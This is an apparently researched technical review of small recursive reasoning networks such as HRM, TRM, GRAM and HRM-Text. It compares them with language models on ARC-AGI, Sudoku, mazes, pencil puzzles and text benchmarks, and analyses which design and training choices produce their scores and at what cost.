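HRM's score fell when ARC Prize tested it on semi-private tasks. The book chapter *ARC-AGI and Small Models* describes an independent reproduction of TRM by Ronan McGovern. He trained a 7-million-parameter TRM for 48 hours on public tasks, then fine-tuned it on the hidden tasks' example pairs within the limits of the ARC Prize competition. It scored roughly 10% on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 and 6.67% on the semi-private ones. The semi-private score is still above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4.9%, but only by about two tasks.

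The comparison also depends on whether the language model can use tools. Conventional programs solve Sudokus and mazes easily, so a language model that can write and run code can write a solver that is right every time instead of reasoning through 81 cells in text. Defenders of recursive reasoners can fairly reply that this tests the program and not the network. That is a good reason to exclude code when comparing how well the architectures reason, but not when comparing what AI systems can do, because people routinely give language models the ability to run code.

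Finally, a language model takes every test with the same weights, while each TRM score comes from a network trained for that benchmark. Shakhvalieva and colleagues tried to train a single network of 27.3 million parameters on Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic and Conway's Game of Life. It reached 28.2% on arithmetic, stayed below 0.1% on the Game of Life, and solved no Sudokus or mazes. It got 87.5% of the individual maze symbols right, but that is a poor measure of success when the whole route has to be correct. This was a single run that ended after 300 of the planned 2,000 passes through the data, so it is weak evidence that one such network can't learn all four tasks.

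Sghaier and colleagues, however, had success training one 7-million-parameter TRM on six kinds of logic puzzle at once. They used about 99,000 training examples, counting rotated, reflected and partly solved copies of each puzzle. The model solved every test puzzle of one kind and 62.6% of those from the other five. All six kinds fit on a grid of at most 10×10 and use a shared set of symbols, so a small network can evidently cover several kinds of puzzle if they look enough alike.

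### Adding randomness: Probabilistic TRM and GRAM

TRM is deterministic, so it makes the same mistakes each time it runs on the same puzzle. Sghaier and colleagues tracked its latent state on puzzles it failed and saw it circle within what they call a bad basin, a region where every state converts to a wrong answer. On some other puzzles, the state spent several refinement steps in a bad basin before jumping out, after which the answer became correct almost at once.

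Probabilistic TRM makes such jumps more likely without retraining. It runs many copies of a trained TRM, often 100, on the same puzzle. At each refinement step, it adds a different random vector to each copy's latent state, so the copies diverge. It then submits the answer from the copy with the highest halting signal, which is TRM's estimate of whether its grid is correct.

If each copy escapes independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *K* copies escapes is

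1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*

On one puzzle that the plain TRM failed, 8 of 100 noisy copies succeeded. At that rate, at least one copy would succeed about a third of the time with five copies, 88% of the time with 25, and almost always with 100. Running one copy for longer helps much less for the same amount of computing. On a validation set of logic puzzles, going from 16 refinement steps to 1,600 raised the plain TRM's score from 81.2% to 83.4%, while 100 noisy copies with 16 steps each reached 94.6%.

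All this depends on recognising the copy that got out. On Sudoku-Extreme, the halting signal does so nearly perfectly, and accuracy rises from 87.3% to 98.75%. That takes 100 copies with 64 refinement steps each, or 134,400 network calls per puzzle, 400 times as many as TRM normally makes. (On the logic puzzles, stopping as soon as one copy is confident cut the computing about twentyfold without losing accuracy.)

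On Maze-Hard, at least one copy matched the answer key for 95.7% of the mazes, but using the halting signal to choose among the copies gave a matching route for only 84.5%. Taking the most common answer gave 87.0%. On ARC-AGI-2, the noise left the standard two-attempt score unchanged at 9.7%. Sghaier and colleagues suspect that the method helps less where a correct answer is harder to verify. That would make sense, because a finished Sudoku can be checked against fixed rules, while an ARC grid is only right if the solver has inferred the right rule.

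GRAM, by Baek and colleagues, builds the randomness into training. It has the same two states as TRM, an answer state and a working state. Each time the network computes a new answer state *u*, GRAM adds a random vector *ε*:

*y* = *u* + *ε*, with *ε* drawn from a normal distribution with mean *μ*(*u*) and spread *σ*(*u*)

The network learns both *μ* and *σ*, so it can learn which way to push the state as well as how widely to explore. The difficulty is in teaching it which pushes are good. During training, a second source of random vectors gets to see the correct solution, and the model learns to reach the solution with its help. The ordinary source, which sees only *u*, learns to imitate it. For each refinement step, training tries to maximise

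log *p*(solution | final state) − *β* · KL(informed source ‖ ordinary source)

The first term rewards correct answers. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and *β* sets the weight given to that difference. No solution is available at test time, so GRAM uses only the ordinary source. It can run several times on a puzzle and take a majority vote among its answers.

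On average over three trainings, a single run of GRAM solved 86.6% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles and TRM solved 83.6%. GRAM's three-point lead is uncertain because results vary by one to two points between trainings. Voting among 20 runs raised GRAM's score to 96.1%, a much clearer gain. TRM reached 92.1% with nearly the same amount of arithmetic, using 320 refinement steps in a row. GRAM's runs can happen in parallel, so it took 0.18 seconds per puzzle, while TRM took 2.8 seconds.

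On the public ARC tasks, GRAM scored 50.3% on the first version and 9.5% on the second. The second score varies by 2.5 points between training runs, which is more than its 1.7-point lead over TRM's published 7.8%. Baek and colleagues didn't add voting over random runs on these tasks, because the standard ARC procedure already votes over 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle. In a separate test, random runs added almost nothing once the procedure used 50 altered copies.

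Randomness also lets a network give more than one answer to the same puzzle, which HRM and TRM can't do. Baek and colleagues tested this with N-Queens, where the solver must complete a chessboard so that no queen attacks another. On 10×10 boards, a single run of GRAM gave a valid answer 89.7% of the time, compared with 17.5% for TRM. But Sghaier and colleagues got 82.4% from a plain TRM on boards of the same size, probably because their training data was different. Baek and colleagues trained on boards that came with several different solutions, which a deterministic network can't all match, while Sghaier and colleagues used only boards with a single solution.

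When Baek and colleagues removed GRAM's learned push and kept only the noise, accuracy on Sudoku barely changed, at 96.0%, but accuracy on 8×8 N-Queens fell from 100% to 62.1%. Plain noise seems to be enough for puzzles with one solution, such as Sudoku, which fits the results of Probabilistic TRM.

### Pencil Puzzle Bench

The strongest recent case for small models comes from Pencil Puzzle Bench, a collection of 62,231 logic puzzles that Justin Waugh released in March 2026. Some ask the solver to shade cells, others to place lamps or digits, and the rules are always known. Sghaier and colleagues compared Probabilistic TRM with language models on 49 of the benchmark's 300 official test puzzles:

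| Puzzle (number tested) | Probabilistic TRM | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Seven language models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku (15) | 97.8% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 46.7% |
| Light Up (8) | 100% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Nurikabe (9) | 88.9% | 44.4% | 0.0% | 44.4% |
| Heyawake (7) | 85.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Tapa (10) | 80.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| All 49 | 91.2% | 34.7% | 24.5% | 55.1% |
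| Cost per attempt | $0.001 | $2.91 | $1.79 | $2.66 |

The scores for Claude and GPT-5.2 come from a single prompt, with both models at high reasoning settings. The last column counts a puzzle as solved if any of seven leading models solved it by any method. This count is generous because in practice someone would have to know which of the seven answers was right.

The last column includes some attempts in which a language model could play move by move and check each move against a perfect verifier. Only 9.6% of the failed single-prompt attempts were retried this way, so the column's 55.1% probably understates what the models could do with that help.

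The test also had only 49 puzzles. One Heyawake puzzle changes the score for that type by 14 points, so the results for individual puzzle types are rough. The overall gap of 56 points between Probabilistic TRM and Claude is too large to be due to chance, but it still compares a specialist with generalists. The network had trained on 7,810 Sudoku examples and 42,108 Heyawake examples (again counting altered copies), and nobody outside the companies knows how many such puzzles the language models had seen. An ordinary transformer trained on the same puzzles solved only 2.0%, so the looping matters here too.

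### Language models in late 2026

Language models have improved far more on ARC than the small networks, which have improved only a little. The looped network by Shakhvalieva and colleagues, with 13.6 million parameters, scored 59.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 11.7% on ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI and Small Models* reports that language models with supporting software had passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 by May 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 had reached 85% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.1%, compared with 16.0% for Grok 4 in the 2025 table.

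NVARC, the team that won the 2025 competition, combined test-time training, 103,000 synthetic puzzles and components based on TRM, a recursive reasoner. It scored 24.03% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, and Faisal reports that four teams passed 85%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22% on the competition's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. It uses an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to run offline on four modest graphics processors. Several agents separately write and test programs that turn the input grids into the output grids. Another agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The 2025 tables left out this kind of tool use, which works here on puzzles that have no ready-made solver.

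The same system scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3, the version with interactive games. Tufa Labs won that competition with a final score of 72.56%. The commercial model GPT-6.2 Astra has reached 100%, but only with software suited to it.

That software makes a large difference. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes a standard set-up, which carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep, from a provider's adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning state and condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with the adapter, and Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the software for the higher figure. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It seems fairer to credit both of Astra's scores to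 the model and its software together. The same goes for TRM, whose ARC scores depend on the vote over 1,000 altered puzzles.

The cost of an answer varies even more than the scores. ARC Prize spent $26,000 to test GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games with the standard set-up, or about $470 per game. An answer to a pencil puzzle cost a tenth of a cent with Probabilistic TRM and $2.91 with Claude Opus 4.6. These two pencil-puzzle figures are only roughly comparable, because the first covers just the rent of a graphics processor for about a second and a half, while the second is a commercial price. Neither includes a separate amount for training.

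Leaving training out of TRM's cost on ARC would be misleading, since TRM has to train on the example pairs of every new set of tasks. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained it for three days on four H100 processors. At the $2.50 an hour per processor that Sghaier and colleagues assume, that comes to $720, or $1.80 for each of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. NVARC's much better system cost $0.20 per task on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize.

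At least one small model is cheaper than TRM. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It generates grids one symbol at a time, as a language model generates text, and it matches TRM's score on the public tasks. So a small, cheap model can reach that score on ARC without latent reasoning.

Small networks still lead on Sudoku-Extreme, Maze-Hard and most of the pencil puzzles when the language models work without code, but they no longer lead on any version of ARC. Shakhvalieva and colleagues suggest that a language model could call such a network as a tool. A conventional solver would be a better tool for Sudoku, so the idea makes most sense for problems with many solved examples and no fast, exact method. The small networks' lead may also be out of date, because the language models in these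 Sudoku and maze tests range from DeepSeek R1 to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6-27B, and none of the tests includes GPT-6 Astra or its successor.

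## What produces the scores

Two months after HRM came out, ARC Prize ran it on hidden tasks and then changed its parts one at a time to find out which ones produced the score. The fast and slow modules, which Wang and colleagues had credited, mattered little on ARC. The refinement loop and the way HRM learns each task mattered much more.

### HRM on hidden tasks

HRM solved 32% of the 100 semi-private tasks in ARC-AGI-1, compared with about 41% of the public ones. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved 2% of 120 tasks, which ARC Prize did not consider meaningful progress. The runs cost $1.48 and $1.68 per task, respectively, which is high for such a small model because the cost included training.

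ARC Prize put HRM's nine-point drop on ARC-AGI-1 at the high end of normal variation. It would have expected a fall to around 10% or lower if Wang and colleagues had overfitted HRM to the public tasks, so the 32% score is a real result. The exact size of the drop means little, because with only 100 hidden tasks, chance alone can easily move a score like this by five points in either direction.

### Taking HRM apart

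Konstantin Schürholt, a researcher at the AI lab Ndea, led the experiments, which used the public evaluation tasks. His team replaced HRM's two modules with one ordinary transformer of the same size, 27 million parameters, and changed nothing else. Without any tuning, the transformer scored within about 5 points of HRM. The two scored the same with a single refinement step. HRM did better with more steps, but the gap narrowed again as the number of steps grew. HRM also does more computation per step, which may explain part of its lead.

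"Everything else" included the refinement loop, so the ordinary transformer looped too. The experiment is evidence against the hierarchy being what produces the scores, but it doesn't show whether looping helps.

ARC Prize tested looping separately by training versions of HRM with different maximum numbers of refinement steps. Going from one step to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Learned halting changed the score by only a few points compared with always running 16 steps.

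The team then varied only the number of steps at test time. A model trained with up to 16 steps but limited to one at test time scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one step. Letting it take more steps at test time added a smaller gain. So on ARC, most of the benefit of looping comes from using it in training.

TRM behaves the same way. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo et al., 2025) examined the trained copy of TRM that ARC Prize had used to verify TRM's scores. That copy already scored 38.25% when its answer was decoded after the first recursion step, compared with 40.50% after the full recursion.

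Looping in training may help a model that then answers in one step because the half-finished states it produces work like extra training data. This is a guess, but it would fit ARC Prize's result. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) points out that HRM's training resembles that of consistency models, image generators that learn to turn a picture with any amount of noise straight into a clean one. HRM is likewise trained to go straight to the answer from many half-finished states.

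Finally, ARC Prize varied the number of altered copies of each task. HRM used 1,000, but 300 did nearly as well, and even 30 came within 4% of the best result. The copies helped more in training than in the final vote.

Voting still helps TRM a good deal. When Roye-Azar and colleagues gave it each test grid once, unaltered, its top answer was right on 29.25% of tasks. Voting over 1,000 copies of each grid raised this to 40.00%. ARC Prize compared larger and smaller pools of votes, while Roye-Azar and colleagues compared a full pool with no voting, so the two findings are compatible if a fairly small number of votes provides most of the gain.

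The network learns from the copies that a rule stays the same when the colours change or the grid turns. A designer can also build some of this knowledge into the network. *Symbol-Equivariant Recurrent Reasoning Models* (Freinschlag, Bertram and colleagues, 2026) describes a looped network whose architecture treats all colours alike. It needed 8 copies of each task instead of 1,000, and with 2 million parameters it scored 45.3% on ARC-AGI-1, about the same as TRM.

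### The puzzle embedding

HRM and TRM receive a puzzle embedding instead of a task's example pairs. HRM's software splits every task into separate input-output pairs and labels each pair with a code for the task and a code for the alteration applied to it, such as a particular rotation and recolouring. The label selects one vector from a large table, and the network receives this vector, the puzzle embedding, along with the input grid.

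A task's rule might be to move every object to the bottom. At first, the task's vector contains nothing about moving objects. Each time a pair from this task comes up in training, the program adjusts the shared weights and the vector to bring the output closer to the correct one. Eventually the network, given this vector, moves objects to the bottom. At test time, it gets the same vector with a new grid and has to apply the same rule. Shakhvalieva and colleagues describe the vector as the only channel between a task's examples and its test grid.

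The table of vectors is much bigger than the network. HRM trained on 960 tasks for ARC-AGI-1, with up to 1,000 altered copies of each, so the table can have close to a million entries. At 512 numbers per entry, that is nearly 500 million numbers, which the usual parameter counts (27 million for HRM and 7 million for TRM) leave out. Most of these numbers are there only because every altered copy has its own entry, but "tiny" still describes the network better than it describes the whole ARC system.

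This design ties the model to the tasks in its training set. A task that was absent from training has no vector, so the network has no basis for choosing which rule to apply. When Roye-Azar and colleagues tested TRM, it scored 40% with the correct identifiers and solved nothing with blank or random ones.

The score of zero doesn't show that TRM had stored the answers, because anyone would fail if asked to apply a rule without being told which one. Roye-Azar and colleagues suggest that the vector works like a key that retrieves a program for the task, which the shared network then runs. They present this as a hypothesis because they examined only the network's inputs and outputs.

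Recursive reasoning doesn't require the embedding. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that earlier versions of HRM took the example pairs as input instead. They said this worked well on larger collections of ARC-like tasks, but embeddings did much better on ARC itself, where examples are scarce. ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments.

### Training on the test's own examples

HRM was trained on 960 tasks: the 400 public training tasks, 160 tasks from a related collection called ConceptARC, and the 400 evaluation tasks on which it would be scored. When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the example pairs of the evaluation tasks, it still scored 31%, compared with 41% when trained on all 960 tasks.

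HRM kept about three quarters of its score without training on other tasks, so most of its ability on a task comes from test-time training on that task's own examples. ARC Prize describes this training as writing a small program for each task into the network, which then takes the test grid as its next input.

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, took this approach to its limit. For each task, their system, CompressARC, trains a new network of 76,000 parameters on that task alone for about 20 minutes. It solved 20% of the public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize gave the work third place among its 2025 papers.

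CompressARC rests on the idea that the shortest description of a puzzle has to make use of its rule. The network turns a random input *z* into a full set of grids, including the missing answer. Training adjusts the network and the distribution of *z* to minimise

KL(distribution of *z* ‖ standard normal distribution) + error on the known grids

The first term measures how much information *z* has to carry about this puzzle. The second measures how much more information is needed to correct the network's mistakes on the given grids. Their sum approximates the length of a program that prints the puzzle. The sum doesn't depend on the missing grid, so the network fills it in using whatever pattern gave the other grids a short description. In one task, the solver has to colour boxes according to the side of the grid they are on. After training, *z* held the positions of the dividing lines and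 a table that matched four directions to four colours.

ARC Prize expected that HRM, if trained on one task at a time, would score about the same as CompressARC, but it didn't have time to test this. A control by Liao and Gu suggests that HRM might score lower. They trained a U-Net, a standard image network, on single tasks in the same way, and it solved 0.75% of them. CompressARC does better because Liao and Gu designed its layers for ARC. The layers treat colours, rotations and reflections as interchangeable and can do things like extend a line across a grid. HRM has none of this built in, though it would learn some of it from altered copies of the tasks. If HRM did badly on single tasks, much of its 31% would have to come from training on 400 tasks together, and transfer between tasks would matter more than ARC Prize concluded.

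**Did the test leak into training?** HRM and TRM train on the evaluation tasks, but only on the example pairs, which every solver is meant to study, and never on the test outputs. ARC Prize and Roye-Azar and colleagues both conclude that there was no leakage in the usual sense, and HRM's 32% on tasks that its designers couldn't download is good evidence for that. Some of the suspicion of leakage may come from ARC Prize's summary, which attributes most of the performance to "memorizing solutions". HRM memorises how to carry out each task's rule, but it still has to apply the rule to a new grid.

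A better objection concerns what the score measures. Chollet wanted problems that a system could not have prepared for. A language model must work out the rule from a few examples in its prompt, with its weights fixed, while HRM is trained for hours on altered copies of the same examples. The benchmark allows both ways of learning a rule from a few examples, but only the language model can take on a new task without being trained again.

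### What looping adds on other puzzles

On ARC, then, a loop is useful mainly in training. To see what it does elsewhere, Shakhvalieva and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer that goes through its layers once and compared it with looped networks on the same data. The scores are in percent:

| Test | No loop | HRM | TRM | Their looped network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 33.5 | 40.3 | 44.6 | 59.5 |
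| Sudoku-Extreme | 18.3 | 50.0 | 87.4 | 98.4 |
| Maze-Hard | 8.0 | 71.1 | 80.0 | 84.7 |
| Arithmetic, results in the trained range | 78.5 | 92.0 | 98.8 | 96.3 |
| Arithmetic, larger results | 7.5 | 13.8 | 36.2 | 71.2 |
| Game of Life | 8.2 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 66.1 |

The network without a loop scores only seven points below HRM on ARC-AGI-1, but far below it on Sudoku and mazes. In the Game of Life task, a network must predict a grid of cells after a given number of updates. HRM and TRM do no better on this task than the network without a loop, so a loop isn't enough by itself. Shakhvalieva and colleagues' own model also limits how far the state can move per update and makes other changes to training.

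With 16 refinement steps, HRM does 48 times as much computation per answer as the network without a loop, and TRM does 84 times as much, so some of the gap could come from extra computation of any kind. Two controls suggest that reusing the weights also matters. In the comparison by Huang and colleagues, a looped network did far better on new Sudokus than a network of equal depth with separate weights. *Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a version of TRM trained with matched capacity that reuses each weight a seventh as often. It solved 69.8% of Sudokus, compared with 84.1% for the usual version.

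Sudoku also differs from ARC in when the loop helps. Freinschlag and colleagues stopped trained models early and counted the Sudokus they had solved:

| Refinement steps at test time | 1 | 4 | 16 | 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2.0% | 49.4% | 63.5% | 68.2% |
| TRM with attention | 2.5% | 55.5% | 72.0% | 79.8% |

After one step, these models have solved almost nothing, whereas TRM has reached nearly its full ARC score. This is probably because solving a hard Sudoku takes a long series of deductions, each depending on earlier ones, while many ARC rules, once learned, take only a few operations to apply.

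A loop helps with Sudoku when it goes back over the whole puzzle. Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, compared HRM with two looped transformers that have a single state, a transformer without a loop, and a GRU, an older kind of recurrent network. The GRU's loop carries its state from one cell to the next and passes through the puzzle only once. The GRU and the transformer without a loop both ended with more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong, while HRM and the looped transformers kept correcting their grids over 16 steps.

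One of the single-state transformers also solved slightly more puzzles than HRM, so the hierarchy seems no more necessary on Sudoku than on ARC. Ge and colleagues had reached the same conclusion a year earlier. They removed HRM's slow module, doubled the fast one to eight layers, and got similar accuracy on Sudoku while cutting training time from 4 hours 21 minutes to 1 hour 48 minutes.

The single-state network by Glass and colleagues, which beat TRM on Sudoku, extends this to other puzzles. It reached 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1, 5.4 points above TRM's published score. On six kinds of pencil puzzle its best result was 84.7%, compared with 76.3% for TRM. (On ARC-AGI-2 it led by half a point, which is less than one task.)

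Glass and colleagues also found that much of the maze score depends on how the training data were prepared. When a maze has several shortest routes, the answer key contains the one that the original search program chose. TRM's code makes extra training mazes by rotating or reflecting a maze together with its marked route. But the search program would often have chosen a different route through the altered maze, so training on these copies reinforces route choices that conflict with the test answers. Adding them cut TRM's accuracy from 84.6% to 11.7%. When Glass and colleagues recomputed the route for each copy, the same network's accuracy peaked at 94.5%. That is a bigger improvement than most architecture changes have produced on this test.

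### New puzzles, new sizes and new rules

TRM solves most of the 423,000 test Sudokus after training on reshuffled copies of 1,000 puzzles, so it has learned something general about 9×9 Sudoku. This doesn't show whether it has learned the rules, which a person can apply to a smaller grid without further practice.

Freinschlag and colleagues trained models on 9×9 Sudoku grids and tested them on other sizes. HRM and TRM solved none of 288 mini-Sudokus, which have 4×4 grids and use only the digits 1 to 4. HRM filled in 29% of the empty cells correctly and TRM 46%, where guessing would give 25%. Neither can attempt a 16×16 or 25×25 grid, because they learn a separate vector for each digit and have none for numbers above 9.

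Freinschlag and colleagues conclude that HRM and TRM "did not learn the intrinsic Sudoku rules". That may be too strong. Both models take in the grid as one long sequence of cells and encode each cell's position in it. The cell directly below another is nine places later in a 9×9 grid, but four places later in a 4×4 grid. A network that had learned "no repeats in a column" as a rule about cells nine places apart would apply it to the wrong cells in a 4×4 grid. But even then, what it had learned would not transfer to grids of other sizes.

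Their own network avoids both problems. It encodes rows and columns separately and has a vector for every combination of cell and digit, with the same starting vector for all digits. One set of layers compares cells with each other and another compares digits, so a new digit is one more item to compare. After training only on 9×9 grids, it solved 95.5% of the mini-Sudokus, even though their boxes are 2×2 instead of 3×3.

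The model solved none of the 216 puzzles at 16×16 or the 42 at 25×25, although it got 52% and 31% of the empty cells right, far above the 6% and 4% expected from guessing. OpenAI's open language model GPT-OSS-20B, working without tools, had roughly the opposite pattern of results from HRM and TRM. It solved every mini-Sudoku but only about 22% of a sample of 9×9 puzzles, and gave no usable answers on the larger grids.

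Shakhvalieva and colleagues also tested models beyond their training range, training them on arithmetic expressions with results up to 101 and testing them on results from 102 to 201. TRM lost almost two thirds of its accuracy, and their own model lost about a quarter. On the Game of Life, their model did about as well on new starting patterns, and on later steps of patterns from training, as on its ordinary test. So with suitable design and training, looped networks can generalize somewhat beyond their training examples, within the same kind of problem.

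These experiments show that the networks can generalise to new instances of a puzzle or rule they were trained on. None shows a network solving a kind of puzzle that was missing from its training. Sghaier and colleagues' TRM handled six kinds of puzzle, but it had trained on all six. Each ARC task has a new rule, but HRM and TRM are trained on example pairs for each rule, and they score zero without a trained vector for the task.

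ARC Prize doubts that HRM's approach will get further than this. HRM produces output grids directly and leaves its rule implicit, whereas a solver that writes programs states its rule in a form that another system could run or reuse. ARC Prize hypothesises that an implicit rule will not generalise, but it has not tested this. Wang and colleagues report that HRM could learn from examples in its input, given enough ARC-like tasks, which is some reason to keep the question open.

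## Whether the method carries over to language

On a puzzle, HRM and TRM process the whole grid at once and can revise any cell until the last pass. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and normally can't change a token after writing it. A recursive reasoner that writes text has to run its loop, commit to a token, and run the loop again for the next one.

Early attempts to apply the method to language did poorly. Rauba, Fanconi and van der Schaar (2026), in *Tiny Autoregressive Recursive Models*, rebuilt TRM so that each position could draw only on earlier positions, and reset both of its states on every run. They gave every model the same compute, 12 passes through a transformer block, and tested each one on copying, reversing and adding short strings of characters. An ordinary transformer with 12 separate blocks copied and reversed perfectly and got 80%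 of the characters right on addition. A single block that ran 12 times did equally well on copying and reversing, and got 66% on addition. TRM got 10% to 12% on all three tasks, which is close to chance. Copying takes no reasoning, so TRM probably failed to train properly, which makes the result weak evidence about what a looped network could do at its best.

Recursion did better at writing short Python programs. In *Evaluating Tiny Recursive Models Across Training for Code Generation*, Sirivella, Newaz and Melo (2026) trained a 28-million-parameter TRM on about 38,000 descriptions paired with code. It beat a two-layer transformer with the same number of parameters and closed about half the gap to a 20-layer transformer, which has the same effective depth as this TRM but ten times as many weights in its layers. Each TRM training step took about 175 times as much computation as a step for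 the two-layer model. The 20-layer model had the best peak performance of the three but then overfitted, while TRM held steady. As on Sudoku, reusing weights helped when training examples were scarce. Language models usually train on trillions of tokens, so they may not need this help.

*Stream Recursion Model (SRM)* (2026) reports that the original HRM couldn't handle language datasets at all. A modified version, with learned connections between its modules, performed about as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

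Sapient Intelligence released HRM-Text, a model with 1 billion parameters, in May 2026. The company trained it from random weights in 46 hours for about $1,500. On school maths, it outscores several open models two to seven times its size.

### How HRM-Text works

Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*, the page that accompanies the released weights, gives the loop in a few lines of code. In the notation used for HRM, it is:

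```
zH = embed(text so far)
zL = fixed starting values
repeat 2 times:
    repeat 3 times:
        zL = L(zL + zH)
    zH = H(zH + zL)
next token = decode(zH)
```

L and H have 16 layers each, so HRM-Text stores 32 layers and each token passes through 128. The model leaves out much of what HRM used for puzzles. HRM added the clues to the sum on every call of L, while HRM-Text takes in the text only once, as the starting value of zH. It also has no halting signal and no series of up to 16 refinement steps.

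Loops like this are hard to train on text. The gradient for an early call is a product with a factor for every later call, so it can become very large or very small. Eight factors of 2 give 256, and eight factors of ½ give 1/256. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *HRM-Text* that when they sent the gradient back through the whole loop, its size was often ordinary but occasionally spiked. They therefore send it back through only the last two calls at first, as HRM did, and gradually extend this to the last five, the longest stretch that stayed stable.

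The state can also grow as it goes round the loop. Transformers control this with normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. If *f* is what a layer computes from its input *h*, there are two usual places to put it:

```
PostNorm:  new h = Norm(h + f(h))
PreNorm:   new h = h + f(Norm(h))
```

PostNorm keeps *h* at a fixed size, but the gradient has to pass back through every rescaling and can fade. PreNorm lets the gradient flow back through *h* without rescaling, but *h* grows with each layer. Wang and colleagues combine the two in MagicNorm, which uses PreNorm inside each module and adds one normalisation at the module's exit. The state is normalised after each of the eight calls, so it can't keep growing. The gradient passes back through at most five of these exit normalisations, which is too few to weaken it much.

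HRM-Text is also trained differently from most language models, which learn to predict every token of large amounts of raw text. It trains only on instructions paired with responses, and its loss covers only the response. If *q* is the instruction and *a* the response, training minimises −log *P*(*a* | *q*) instead of −log *P*(*q*, *a*). For example, given the question "A farmer has 12 sheep and sells 5. How many are left?", ordinary training would penalise the model for failing to predict "12" and "sheep" as well as for errors in the answer, while HRM-Text's objective penalises only the errors in the answer.

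HRM-Text never has to predict the question, so it can process the question in both directions. In an ordinary language model, each position draws only on earlier ones, so the vectors for "12 sheep" can't reflect what comes later in the question. HRM-Text uses an attention mask called PrefixLM, which lets every position in the instruction draw on every other. It still processes the response strictly left to right.

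### The scores and the compute

Wang and colleagues compare HRM-Text with larger open models on eight benchmarks. Four of them are MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects), GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and DROP (questions that require counting or arithmetic on a passage). Scores are in percent:

| Model | Training tokens | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | MMLU | GSM8K | MATH | DROP |
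|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM-Text 1B | 0.06 trillion | 1 | 60.7 | 84.5 | 56.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 36 trillion | 432 | 64.5 | 53.0 | 34.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9 trillion | 162 | 58.0 | 77.7 | 48.0 | 45.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | 96 | 59.6 | 38.4 | 24.2 | 60.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 6 trillion | 252 | 65.8 | 75.5 | 40.0 | 71.5 |
| Ouro 1.4B (looped) | 7 trillion | 259 | 67.4 | 78.9 | 22.4 | 49.7 |
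| Huginn 3.5B (looped) | 0.8 trillion | 127 | 31.4 | 34.6 | 12.6 | 17.8 |

HRM-Text leads on both maths tests and on DROP. It trails three of the models on MMLU, which depends more on knowing facts. The claim that HRM-Text needed 96 to 432 times less compute than these models comes from the compute column.

None of that saving comes directly from the loop, which makes training more expensive. Training normally takes about 6 FLOP per weight per token: 2 to compute the output and 4 to compute the gradient. Each call in HRM-Text uses half the weights. With *N* weights and *D* tokens, eight calls forward and five back give:

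```
forward:   2 × N × D × (8 × ½) =  8 ND
backward:  4 × N × D × (5 × ½) = 10 ND
total:                           18 ND
```

That is three times the usual 6*ND*, or about 10²¹ FLOP for a billion weights and 60 billion tokens. The total is lower mainly because the model trains on so few tokens, and also because it has fewer weights than most of the other models. The loop can reduce compute only by helping the model learn more from each token.

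Wang and colleagues also say that HRM-Text used roughly 100 to 900 times fewer tokens. The upper figure matches Qwen3.5's 36 trillion tokens divided by HRM-Text's 40 billion unique tokens. But HRM-Text repeated some of its data and trained on 60 billion tokens in total, and using that total makes the ratio 600.

The $1,472 cost covers one successful run on 16 H100 processors for 46 hours, at $2 an hour each. It excludes the cost of producing the training data and of the experiments that led to the design, several of which used about as much compute as the final model.

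### What the recurrence contributes

The best evidence on the loop is an ablation in which Wang and colleagues gave plain transformers and HRM the same parameter count, roughly the same compute, and the same sequence of changes to the training:

| Training | GSM8K: plain | GSM8K: HRM | MATH: plain | MATH: HRM | MMLU: plain | MMLU: HRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, one-way reading | 48.4 | 66.2 | 35.4 | 44.3 | 40.6 | 43.7 |
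| Responses only | 69.8 | 79.9 | 47.0 | 54.2 | 47.7 | 50.6 |
| Responses only, two-way reading | 75.1 | 84.5 | 48.4 | 56.2 | 53.2 | 60.7 |

On GSM8K, the full recipe raises a plain transformer's score from 48.4% to 84.5%, a gain of 36 points. The new objective adds 21 of them, the mask 5, and the recurrence a little over 9. This split depends on the order in which the parts are added, and recurrence adds almost 18 points if it goes in first. Recurrence therefore accounts for between a quarter and a half of the gain, and the way of training accounts for the rest.

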